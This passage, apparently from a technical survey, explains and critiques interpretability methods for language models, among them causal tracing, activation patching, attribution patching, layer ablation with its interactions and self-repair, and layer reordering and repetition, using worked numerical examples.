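Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, needs only one prompt. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" (answer: "Seattle"), then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the residual stream from the first run at one position after one layer.

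Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. At the same token, restoring the outputs of several neighbouring layers at once recovered up to 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention.

To test the role of the MLPs, they held the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their noisy values and restored the stream again. Restoring it no longer helped in the lowest layers but worked almost as well as before in higher layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not have this effect. This suggests that the MLPs between the lowest layers and these higher layers use the subject's name to look up facts about it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the analysis on Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of fixing the MLP outputs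 and fixing the attention outputs differed most in layers 3 to 10.

### Noise compared with a second prompt

Zhang and Nanda tested whether such findings depend on the use of noise. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL with different subjects, such as "The Eiffel Tower" and "The Colosseum". When they corrupted the subject with noise and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. When they swapped the subject instead, the peak was barely visible. Across the different numbers of layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They don't conclude that the results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper peak.

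A second experiment suggests that adding noise disrupts the model's mechanism as well as removing information. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some of its attention heads do this by copying the name they attend to, and they normally put 58% of their attention on "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", these heads put 26% on "Mary" and 21% on the first "John". Restoring the activations that direct these heads brought the normalised effect to 1.04 when the names had been swapped, but only to 0.49 when noise had been added.

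They therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible, and patching single layers before groups. They also prefer logit differences to probabilities, because researchers who measure probabilities can miss components that work against the correct answer. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 3%, no patch can lower it by more than three percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda also recommend swapping tokens and using logit differences, and they advise testing several kinds of corrupted prompt, since each reveals different components.

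### Why late patches usually succeed

Many studies patch the residual stream after a layer rather than the layer's own output. The stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every layer so far, so a successful patch after layer 20 is not evidence about layer 20 in particular.

If a researcher replaces the stream after layer 20 at every position with the stream from the donor run, layers 21 onwards receive exactly what they received in that run, so they compute the donor's answer. The same is true at every depth in every model. The effect is therefore always 1, and the researcher learns nothing from measuring it.

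Patching one position at a time avoids this, but the ends of the resulting curve are still fixed in advance. Before layer 1, the vector at "=" is the same in "3 + 4 =" and "3 + 5 =", so patching it does nothing. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from this vector alone, so patching it reproduces the donor's answer. At the position of the changed number, the reverse is true:

| Part of the stream replaced | Effect before layer 1 | Effect after the last layer |
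|---|---|---|
| Every position | 1 | 1 |
| The changed number ("4" or "5") | 1 | 0 |
| The final position ("=") | 0 | 1 |

At the final position, the effect must rise from 0 to 1 at some depth whatever the model does, so the useful evidence is the layer where the rise begins. If it begins at layer 15, information about the second number has reached the final position by then. A strong effect at layer 30 is much less informative, because information that arrived earlier normally remains in the residual stream.

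Every rise in the curve comes from attention bringing information to the final position, so the curve doesn't show where the model does the arithmetic. For example, patching the final position after layer 19 and patching it after layer 20 can differ in effect only because of what layer 20's attention gathers from earlier positions. It gathers base activations when the patch comes before that layer and donor activations when it comes after. Layer 20's MLP adds no difference of its own, because it works on each position separately and, given the same input, produces the same output as in the donor run. If "3", "+" and "5" have all reached "=" by layer 15, the effect may already be 1 there, even if layers 16 to 30 do all the adding.

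Patching a layer's own contribution gives more specific evidence. Write Δ for the donor run's value minus the base run's. At the final position, where both prompts have the same token, replacing the whole stream after layer 20 changes it by

$$\Delta h_{20} = (\Delta a_1 + \Delta m_1) + (\Delta a_2 + \Delta m_2) + \dots + (\Delta a_{20} + \Delta m_{20})$$

whereas replacing only layer 20's output changes the stream by the last bracket. No rule fixes the effect of that replacement at the last layer, so a late peak is informative here.

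If patching a layer changes the answer, that still doesn't show that the layer computed it. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component in the donor run has already received the outputs of that run's earlier components. If layer 18 computes the sum and layer 30 only strengthens it, patching layer 30 alone may be enough to change the answer.

In one example, an imaginary two-layer circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring the activation of one second-layer neuron restores the answer, even though that neuron depends on a first-layer head that moves information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". To trace such dependencies, researchers use path patching, which sends the copied activation to only one chosen later component. It could show, for example, whether layer 18 affects the output directly or through layer 30.

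### An answer found in neither run

A late patch can't simply copy an answer that the donor run never gave. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2025) applies this idea on a large scale with ORION, a collection of 15 datasets in which a model has to find a word in a context in response to a request. Suppose the base prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name, while the donor prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. After the residual stream is patched at the final position, the model could still answer "Bob", copy the donor's answer "Valencia", or apply the donor's question to the base story and answer "Paris".

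On such questions, Pythia-2.8b gave all three kinds of answer, depending on which layer was patched. Patching before layer 13 left the base answer unchanged. With a patch around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the base story as accurately as it answers ordinary questions. With a patch after layer 27, it mostly gave the donor's answer, as any model would when patched near its output.

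The switch to the combined answer was abrupt, from none to nearly all between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model interprets the question over several layers at the question's own tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the final position. This would fit the rule that only attention can raise the curve, and it would mean that layer 15 need not be where the model interprets the question.

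They tested 18 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on tasks from six areas that included question answering, translation, factual recall and reading code. They kept only the pairs of model and task in which the model succeeded at least 70% of the time. In 98 of the 106 remaining pairs, the combined answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers. The patch worked even when one prompt put the question before the story and the other put it after.

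In most models, the best depth was similar across tasks but earlier for simple pattern copying. In Llama 2 70B, it was between layers 39 and 43 for every task. The main exceptions to the overall trend were large models on an abstract pattern-copying task.

The regularity was weaker for single components. In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads contributed to the answer only when the city had a particular name, such as Cusco. A description of what the layers do can therefore hold across prompts even when different heads contribute to the answer.

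Variengien and Winsor also used the patch to protect models from distracting text that made them output an unrelated word. They copied the request from a single human-checked prompt into each affected run, which raised accuracy from 0% to 70.5% in Pythia-410m and from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b.

### A late patch in a board game

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe and then patched activations between 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves. At the position where the model gives its answer, they replaced the residual stream from one board with that from the other, the donor board. Patching after layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the donor board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch. Patching after layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change the model's behaviour. Nagar and Tan conclude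 that the decision lies in the late layers.

Control patches from a random unrelated board changed the prediction in only 12 cases. This presumably counts only changes to the paired board's best move, since a late patch from any board should tend to make the model predict that board's own move. If so, the control shows that the patch's effect depends on the content of the donor board and isn't just a result of disrupting the model.

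We can infer little about layer 25 from the success there, because only three layers remain before the output. The success rate may also be close to the maximum possible. The strongest model chose the best move about 74% of the time, so even a perfect copy of the donor's state would have produced the best move in only about 74% of cases, unless the pairs included only boards that the model played correctly.

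The failures at layers 13, 17 and 21 suggest that the information that determines the move reaches the answer position only after layer 21. But the middle layers might already have analysed the board at other token positions, which this patch doesn't change. A researcher could test this by patching the activations at the tokens that describe the board, or by patching the layers' own outputs.

### Estimating many patches at once

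GPT-2 XL has 25 attention heads in each of its 48 layers, so patching every head at every position of a 20-token prompt would take 24,000 runs. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest speeding up the search with attribution patching, which estimates the effects from a gradient:

$$F(\text{patched}) - F(\text{base}) \approx (o_{\text{donor}} - o_{\text{base}}) \cdot \nabla_o F$$

Here $o$ is the activation and $F$ is the readout, such as a logit difference. The gradient $\nabla_o F$, computed in the base run, measures how sensitive $F$ is to each entry of $o$. Estimating all 24,000 effects requires only one donor run, one base run and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

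The formula treats the rest of the model as linear, so it is most accurate for small changes. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, with 99% on one. A patch that lowers that position's score by 10 relative to the other would reduce its weight from 0.99 to about 0.004, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.1, because at 0.99 the weight barely responds to small changes. Replacing the whole stream after a layer is a large change, so the estimate is less reliable there than for single heads. It is sensible to shortlist components by gradient and then run the actual patches on them, and on some that the gradient ranked low.

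### Patching part of a vector

A layer's output has thousands of entries, and a researcher may want to change only the part that represents one number. Geiger and colleagues include this case in their theory as a distributed interchange intervention. In its simplest form, the researcher picks a direction $v$ of length 1 and copies only the donor's value along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot (h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, v$$

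Researchers often find $v$ by training it to produce the desired change in the output. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that this can create an illusion. For example, suppose an activation vector has two entries. The first is 1 when the answer is 8 and −1 when it is 7, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on all normal prompts, but setting it to 1 would make the model answer 8. The donor vector is then (1, 0) and the base vector is (−1, 0). Copying the whole vector has no effect, because the second entry stays at 0. But with $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula gives (0, 1), and the answer changes to 8. The patch has used a difference in the first entry, which doesn't affect the output, to activate a route through the second entry that the model doesn't normally use.

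In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because reasonable explanations can also meet it. They also argued that the examples found in real models resulted from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about whether a direction can explain a computation when some of its components have no effect by themselves. In the toy case, patching the whole vector as well reveals the problem. If patching a small part of the vector changes the answer but patching the whole vector doesn't, the researcher has reason to doubt that the model normally uses that part.

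McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edit parts of vectors without a donor run. Their method, DISCOVER, describes an input as a set of fillers, such as the number 3, in particular roles, such as the first factor in a product. It gives each filler a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$, and approximates an activation as

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

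where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and $W$ and $b$ convert the sum to the model's own format. McCoy and colleagues fitted such an equation to each layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for each of six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. When they replaced the model's activations for the input with the equation's output, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

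They then changed single elements. For "−2 + 3 × −4", they subtracted the fitted vector for 3 in its role and added the one for 8 in the same role, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90.3%. Because the vectors are fitted to the activations and not to the desired output, they are less likely than a trained direction to work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

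These edits covered all layers and every token whose vector should contain the number. If they had exactly recreated the activations for "−2 + 8 × −4", the model would necessarily have answered −34, as it does when a patch replaces the stream at every position. The high success rate is therefore evidence that the equation describes how the model represents expressions, but it doesn't show which layers are responsible.

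In a narrower test, McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors at the changed token, which reveals more about which tokens hold the information, though not which layers. Replacing one element with another generally worked almost as well as before, but moving an element to a different role worked much less well. GPT-OSS-20b seems to represent what an element is mainly at that element's own token, and to spread information about how the elements fit together over several tokens.

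## Testing groups of layers together

Most of the experiments so far change one layer or component and leave the others working. If a model gives the same answer after layer 20 is removed, another layer may have compensated, and a researcher has to remove both layers to find out.

Suppose a model answers 90% of arithmetic questions correctly. Its accuracy falls to 88% without layer 10, to 88% without layer 20, and to 30% without both. The interaction of two layers, or of two groups of layers, is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

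$$I(A, B) = E(A \text{ and } B) - E(A) - E(B)$$

Here $E$ is the number of points lost, so the interaction is 60 − 2 − 2 = 56. A positive interaction suggests that each layer can partly compensate for the loss of the other. An interaction of zero means the separate effects add up to the joint effect. The interaction is negative if, for example, layer 20 only processes what layer 10 supplies. Removing either layer might then lower the score by 60 points, and removing both would also lower it by 60, so the interaction would be 60 − 60 − 60 = −60.

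Whether two layers appear to interact depends on how the effect of removing them is measured. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 5 higher than that of the best wrong answer, and layers 10 and 20 each contribute 3 to this lead. Removing either layer leaves a lead of 2 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves −1 and a wrong answer. The interaction is the effect of removing both layers minus the sum of their separate effects. On such prompts it is as large as it can be in accuracy, but in logits it is 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, because neither layer compensates for the loss of the other. Accuracy also has a floor, since a model that starts at 90% on four-option questions can lose only about 65 points before it is guessing. If removing either layer alone lowers accuracy by 50 points, the interaction will be negative even if neither layer affects what the other does. It therefore helps to report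 interactions in logits as well as in accuracy.

### How the rest of the model compensates

Interactions can also arise because later layers behave differently when an earlier one is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for such changes in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they computed how much the attention part directly contributed to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that part's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

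In most layers and on most prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, even though the removal also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

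Some researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. This model was trained without it, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon in single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

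Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation and needs no response from any other layer. The normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the correct token's logit is 15 and this rescaling enlarges it by 2%, it gains 0.3, which would account for all of the repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They also found that self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's original contribution, so that the model does better without the head.

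A positive interaction doesn't show which kind of compensation took place. Suppose an early layer adds 1 to the correct logit. In one model, a later layer normally adds nothing, but it adds 0.7 if the early layer is missing. In another model, the later layer normally subtracts 0.7, but it subtracts nothing if the early layer is missing. The logit then falls by these amounts:

| Later layer's role | Early layer removed | Later layer removed | Both removed | Interaction |
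|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces a missing contribution | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cancels part of a contribution | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The interaction is the same, but the later layer can perform the early layer's function only in the first model. A researcher therefore needs to report each layer's separate effect as well as the interaction.

A layer whose removal changes nothing may therefore still contribute a lot when the model runs normally. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to have backups. One check is to remove the layer while holding all later components at their original values, so that they can't compensate. This measures only the layer's direct contribution to the logits and misses its effects through later layers. Another check is to remove the suspected backup as well.

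Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches that only sort components into important and unimportant. Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few components matter far more than the rest, so those few tend to stand out even if a test underestimates their effects. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

### Interactions in an ordinary run

Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. Each of these layers partly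 undid what the previous one had added. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

Two layers could produce opposite outputs because both respond to the same thing in the prompt, so Patrawala and colleagues also multiplied one layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors between 0 and 2. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer's output pointed in the opposite direction. When a factor of 0 removed the contribution, the next layer's output tended to point in the same direction as the removed contribution, partly restoring it. This effect was strongest in early layers.

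They suggest that a layer proposes several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. For example, the "202" in "1,808,202" might at first lead to vectors for "hundred", "thousand" and "million". They did not test this idea, but cancellation between layers still affects experiments that remove groups of layers. If layer 11 cancels part of layer 10's output, removing a group that starts at layer 11 leaves the uncorrected output in the residual stream, while removing a group that starts at layer 10 takes out both the output and the correction.

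Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured such dependencies between all pairs of layers. They skipped one layer $s$ and recorded how much this changed the update of every later layer $l$, meaning the vector that the layer adds to the stream:

$$D(s, l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Here $\Delta_l$ is the original update and $\tilde{\Delta}_l$ is the update after the intervention. If the original update is (3, 4), with length 5, and the new one is (3, 1), the difference has length 3 and $D$ is 0.6. The method takes little compute, since 32 altered runs per prompt give a value for all 496 pairs of layers in a 32-layer model.

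They intervened in four ways:

- They skipped layer $s$ throughout, both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote the answer.
- They skipped it only while the model processed the prompt, to see whether the loss affected tokens written later.
- They subtracted layer $s$'s original update from the input of one later layer and recomputed only that layer. This measures direct dependence, because the layers in between can't respond.
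- They made the same subtraction only at the positions of newly written tokens.

In all four cases, the largest disturbances tended to come from middle layers. The main model was Qwen3-8B, tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Four other models showed the same general pattern. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into abstract relations that later layers use.

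The experiments support the claim that later layers depend on the middle ones, but are weaker evidence about reasoning. A later layer's update may change because that layer is compensating, as in the Hydra effect, so $D$ can be large even when the answer doesn't change. The subtraction test has another problem when layers correct each other. If layer 10 adds 1 in some direction and layer 11 removes 0.7 of it, only 0.3 reaches layer 12. Subtracting layer 10's full contribution then leaves −0.7, a value the model may never produce by itself. Since the tasks were all mathematical or symbolic, the results also can't show whether the middle layers matter more for reasoning than for ordinary text.

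In a separate test that did measure accuracy, Zhang, Shen and colleagues scored every attention head by how its activity over time related to that of other heads. They intended high scores to identify heads that combine information and low scores to identify heads that preserve it. In a Gemma 3 model, removing the high-scoring heads first lowered accuracy most, removing heads at random lowered it moderately, and removing the low-scoring heads first lowered it least. The high-scoring heads were most common in middle layers, but the researchers selected them by score, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

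### Choosing which layers to group

Accuracy on a set of questions is the more relevant measure for claims about a domain, but it requires a separate test for every group of layers. The number of possible groups grows quickly. A model with 32 layers has 32 blocks of one layer, 31 blocks of two consecutive layers, and so on down to one block of 32, which makes 528. If the layers need not be consecutive, there are $2^{32}$ subsets, or about 4.3 billion. At one second per test, trying them all would take about 136 years. Researchers therefore test only some of the groups:

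| Design for a 32-layer model | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Early, middle and late thirds | 3 |
| Sliding window of five layers | 28 |
| Block grown from the strongest single layer | fewer than 100 |
| Every pair of layers | 496 |
| Every consecutive block | 528 |
| Stepwise search for a set | up to 528 |
| Every subset | about 4.3 billion |

Testing a model in thirds takes little compute, but the boundaries are arbitrary. Suppose a researcher divides the model after layers 11 and 21, and arithmetic depends on layers 9 to 13. Removing either the early or the middle third will then harm arithmetic, so the skill will seem to be spread across both. If the same mechanism were three layers higher, in layers 12 to 16, only the middle third would seem to matter.

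A sliding window removes overlapping groups of layers in turn, for example layers 1 to 5, then 2 to 6. Its width affects the results. If only layer 15 matters, a nine-layer window will do harm in all nine positions that include that layer, so a broad region will appear to matter. If layers 10 and 20 can each compensate for the loss of the other, only a window of at least 11 layers can remove both. Removing narrower windows may then have little or no effect, as happened when Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the relation in one layer at a time.

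To grow a block, a researcher starts with the layer whose removal does the most harm, tests it together with each neighbour, keeps the more harmful pair and continues outwards. This fits the block's width to the model. However, the block can't include a distant backup layer without including every layer in between, and the method has no good starting point if no single layer matters on its own.

A stepwise search can build a set of layers that aren't adjacent. For example, the researcher removes the layer that matters least, tests the remaining layers again, removes the one that now matters least, and continues until the model fails. For a 32-layer model, this takes up to 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 tests. Because each step depends on the previous ones, the search can miss a better combination.

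Any large search will also find some groups by luck. If none of the 528 consecutive blocks had a real effect, and each had a 5% chance of seeming to have one, about 26 would pass the test. The researcher needs to test the chosen group again on prompts that were not used in the search.

### Deleting and reordering layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single transformer layer except the first barely increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

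Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, compared the effects of deleting a layer and swapping it with its neighbour in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. Interventions typically left 72% to 95% of the models' top predictions unchanged. The main exceptions were deleting or moving the first layer, which was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers, which was similarly harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

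Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Both swapped layers receive unusual input but still contribute something useful. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that the order of some operations doesn't matter. They suspect that the residual stream lets a model work like a collection of shallower networks that jointly determine the output, so that losing one rarely changes the result.

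Lad and colleagues propose four stages, based on these and other measurements. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. The next layers build up features of the text, such as facts about a person. After about the halfway point, layers turn these features into predictions of the next token, and the last few layers suppress unsuitable candidates. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently. The interventions mainly distinguish the first and last layers from the middle ones. The boundary between the second and third stages is based on recordings, such as counts of neurons whose output raises or lowers the probability of particular tokens.

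Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried more drastic changes. They compare the middle layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line and each add a few strokes. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they altered a block centred on the middle of the model and widened it step by step. They didn't retrain the model. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

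1. replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer
2. skipping the block
3. giving all its layers the same input and averaging their outputs
4. running its layers in reverse order
5. running them in random order
6. giving them all the same input, as in the third case, but feeding the average back through the block so that it runs three times.

The first result shows that the middle layers are not copies of one another, even though they can process each other's output. Running the layers in the wrong order did less harm than skipping them, so they must still do useful work when their input comes from a different layer than usual.

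Scores fell fastest on GSM8K and ARC, a set of science exam questions. When the layers ran side by side, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. Sun and colleagues infer that reasoning tasks depend more on the order of layers than common-sense questions do. This would make sense if one layer computes an intermediate result that the next one needs.

Answer length may explain part of the difference. On GSM8K, the model writes out a solution. If an altered model still chooses a suitable token 99% of the time, it will get through 100 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. This doesn't explain the decline on ARC, where the model only has to choose an option. The design also can't show which middle layers are needed for mathematics, because every block has the same centre and a wider block always reaches closer to both ends.

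Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, asked whether the interchangeability of layers depends on the kind of reasoning. They trained GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to questions about short texts. Some texts contained conditional rules ("If Dave is nice then he is happy") and others universal ones ("All blue things are nice"). The researchers then replaced the activations after one layer with those after another across the whole prompt and measured the change in the correct answer's logit.

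Although they call this a layer swap, it differs from what Lad and colleagues did. If the stream after layer 5 replaces the stream after layer 8, layer 9 receives a vector without the output of layers 6 to 8, so the model in effect skips them. If the stream after layer 8 replaces the one after layer 5, layers 6 to 8 run twice. Layers that are further apart will tend to seem less interchangeable simply because more layers are skipped or repeated.

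In GPT-2 and Gemma, the middle layers were hard to replace. In DeepSeek, layers became increasingly interchangeable, apparently with depth. Chauhan and colleagues also conclude from the swaps and from patching single words that the models process conditional and universal rules very differently. The contrast between models is a reason not to apply one model's map of layers to another. Its cause is unclear because the models differ in size and architecture, and the researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights but made only small adjustments to the other two.

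### Running a block twice

Repeating layers can even improve a model. In the blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026), independent researcher David Noel Ng describes testing all 3,240 ways of running one block of consecutive layers twice in Qwen2-72B, an open-weight model with 80 layers. Ng did not change the weights. Each version answered 16 very hard arithmetic questions, such as finding the cube root of 74,088,893,247, without writing out steps. It also rated how strongly people in a described situation would feel certain emotions.

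The best block for both tasks combined was layers 45 to 51, counting from zero. Ng repeated these seven layers in a fine-tuned version of the model and submitted it to a public leaderboard with six other benchmarks, where it took first place. The post gives the changes as percentages of the original scores. The last column converts them to points:

| Benchmark | New score | Relative change | Change in points |
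|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 23.72 | +17.72% | +3.6 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 38.97 | +8.16% | +2.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.90 | +2.58% | +0.5 |
| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 58.77 | +2.51% | +1.4 |
| MMLU-PRO (academic knowledge) | 49.20 | +0.31% | +0.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.96 | −2.05% | −1.7 |
| Average | 44.75 | +2.61% | +1.1 |

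Ng chose the block without using these benchmarks, so the gains can't just result from picking the luckiest of 3,240 scores. But the post gives no margins of error, and it doesn't report the model's leaderboard scores with a different block of seven layers repeated. The gains on three of the benchmarks are small enough that chance could plausibly explain them.

Repeating a single middle layer almost never helped. In a newer model, GLM-4.7, repeating a block that began at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended within a narrow range of layers. Shorter blocks made arithmetic worse, and extending the block one layer past that range removed the gain. Repeating the same region did not improve the emotion ratings. Ng concludes that training organises the middle layers into circuits of several layers that work only as complete units, so repeating one layer repeats only part of a circuit.

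There is a simpler explanation for the sharp boundaries, which doesn't require indivisible circuits. Every repeated block has one unnatural join, where the output of its last layer goes back into its first. If this join does a fixed amount of harm and repeating most of the layers does a little good, only longer blocks will show a net gain. Adding a layer whose repetition is harmful could cancel that gain. Small models may also behave differently. *One Layer, +12%*, an Austin's Nerdy Things blog post about 667 configurations of small models, reports in its title a gain from repeating just one layer.

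Even a reliable gain wouldn't show what the seven layers normally do. A second pass might extend the reasoning, as Ng believes, or it might disrupt something in the model that was making its answers worse. Skipping the block would help distinguish these explanations. It should lower the scores on MuSR and MATH if the layers do useful reasoning, and raise the scores if they mainly do harm.

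## Measuring the effect and ruling out general damage

Removing a group of layers often makes a model somewhat worse at many tasks. To claim that the group matters for arithmetic in particular, a researcher has to measure how much the model's arithmetic worsens and show that this isn't just part of a general decline. The choice of measure can also change which layers seem important.

### Four ways to score an answer

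Researchers mostly use four measures. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. The log-probability of the right answer is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. This is 0 if that probability is 1 and negative otherwise. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. In scored free generation, the model writes out a response, and a program or another model checks the final answer.

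Suppose that after "3 + 4 =" the intact model gives "7", "8" and "1" logits of 5, 3 and 2, and that removing layer 20 changes these to 4, 3.5 and 3. If there are no other candidates, the measures change as follows:

| Measure | Intact | Layer 20 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | yes | yes |
| Probability of "7" | 84% | 51% |
| Log-probability of "7" | −0.17 | −0.68 |
| Logit of "7" minus logit of "8" | 2 | 0.5 |

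Accuracy doesn't reflect the change, although the model is now close to answering 8. The other measures do, but they respond to different kinds of damage. If the removal also raised the logits of hundreds of unrelated words, the log-probability of "7" would fall further, but the logit difference would stay at 0.5.

Researchers score an answer of several tokens by adding up the tokens' log-probabilities. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) warns that this favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the total. One correction divides the total by the number of characters, and another subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. If the model instead chooses among the letters A to D, it also has to match its answer to a letter. Removing a layer could disrupt that step while leaving the knowledge intact.

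### The same removals with different scoring

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested how much the scoring method affects conclusions about layers. They removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two of their three scoring methods used the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. In the third, the model generated text until it reached a final answer.

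With the probability-based methods, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. Removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially when the same models had to write their answers to the same benchmark.

They then ran similar tests on other tasks:

| Task | Model | Scoring | Most harmful removals | Largest loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | probability | early layers | 30 |
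| MathQA (maths with answer options) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | probability | early layers, with losses into the middle | 6 |
| Looking up a value by its key | LLaMA-3.1-8B | probability | first few layers | 80 |
| Looking up a value by its key | LLaMA-1 7B | probability | first two layers, with smaller losses in the middle | 60 |
| GSM8K, one or four worked examples | Qwen3-8B | generation | several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 | over 50 |
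| GSM8K, written reasoning | LLaMA-3.1-8B and a distilled version | generation | early and middle layers | 60 or more |

Removing layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B reduced its accuracy on a science quiz less when the prompt supplied relevant evidence, especially when the removed layers were middle or deeper ones. On GSM8K with eight worked examples, removing middle or deep layers severely damaged performance in both model families, though Qwen3-8B's performance fell less with its "thinking" mode on.

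Removing a single attention head was sometimes enough to lower a model's score. In Qwen3-8B's last layer, removing certain heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points, while removing most others had little or no effect. In LLaMA-1, removing one head from layer 8 lowered the score on the lookup task by up to 5 points. Song and colleagues also removed single heads from the distilled model, which DeepSeek trained to reason. Its score fell by at most 3 points for a head in layer 12, 1.5 points for one in layer 18 and 0.8 points for one in layer 30. Chance could plausibly explain the smallest of these drops.

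They also exchanged attention output matrices between the distilled model and the original. Putting one original matrix into the distilled model lowered its score by up to 6 points, mainly in early and middle layers, while putting a distilled matrix into the original model raised its score slightly in the middle layers. When they replaced the distilled model's layers cumulatively, the first few replacements lowered its score by up to 40 points. They infer that the early layers are crucial to the distilled model's reasoning, but the score may also have dropped because layers from two different models work badly together.

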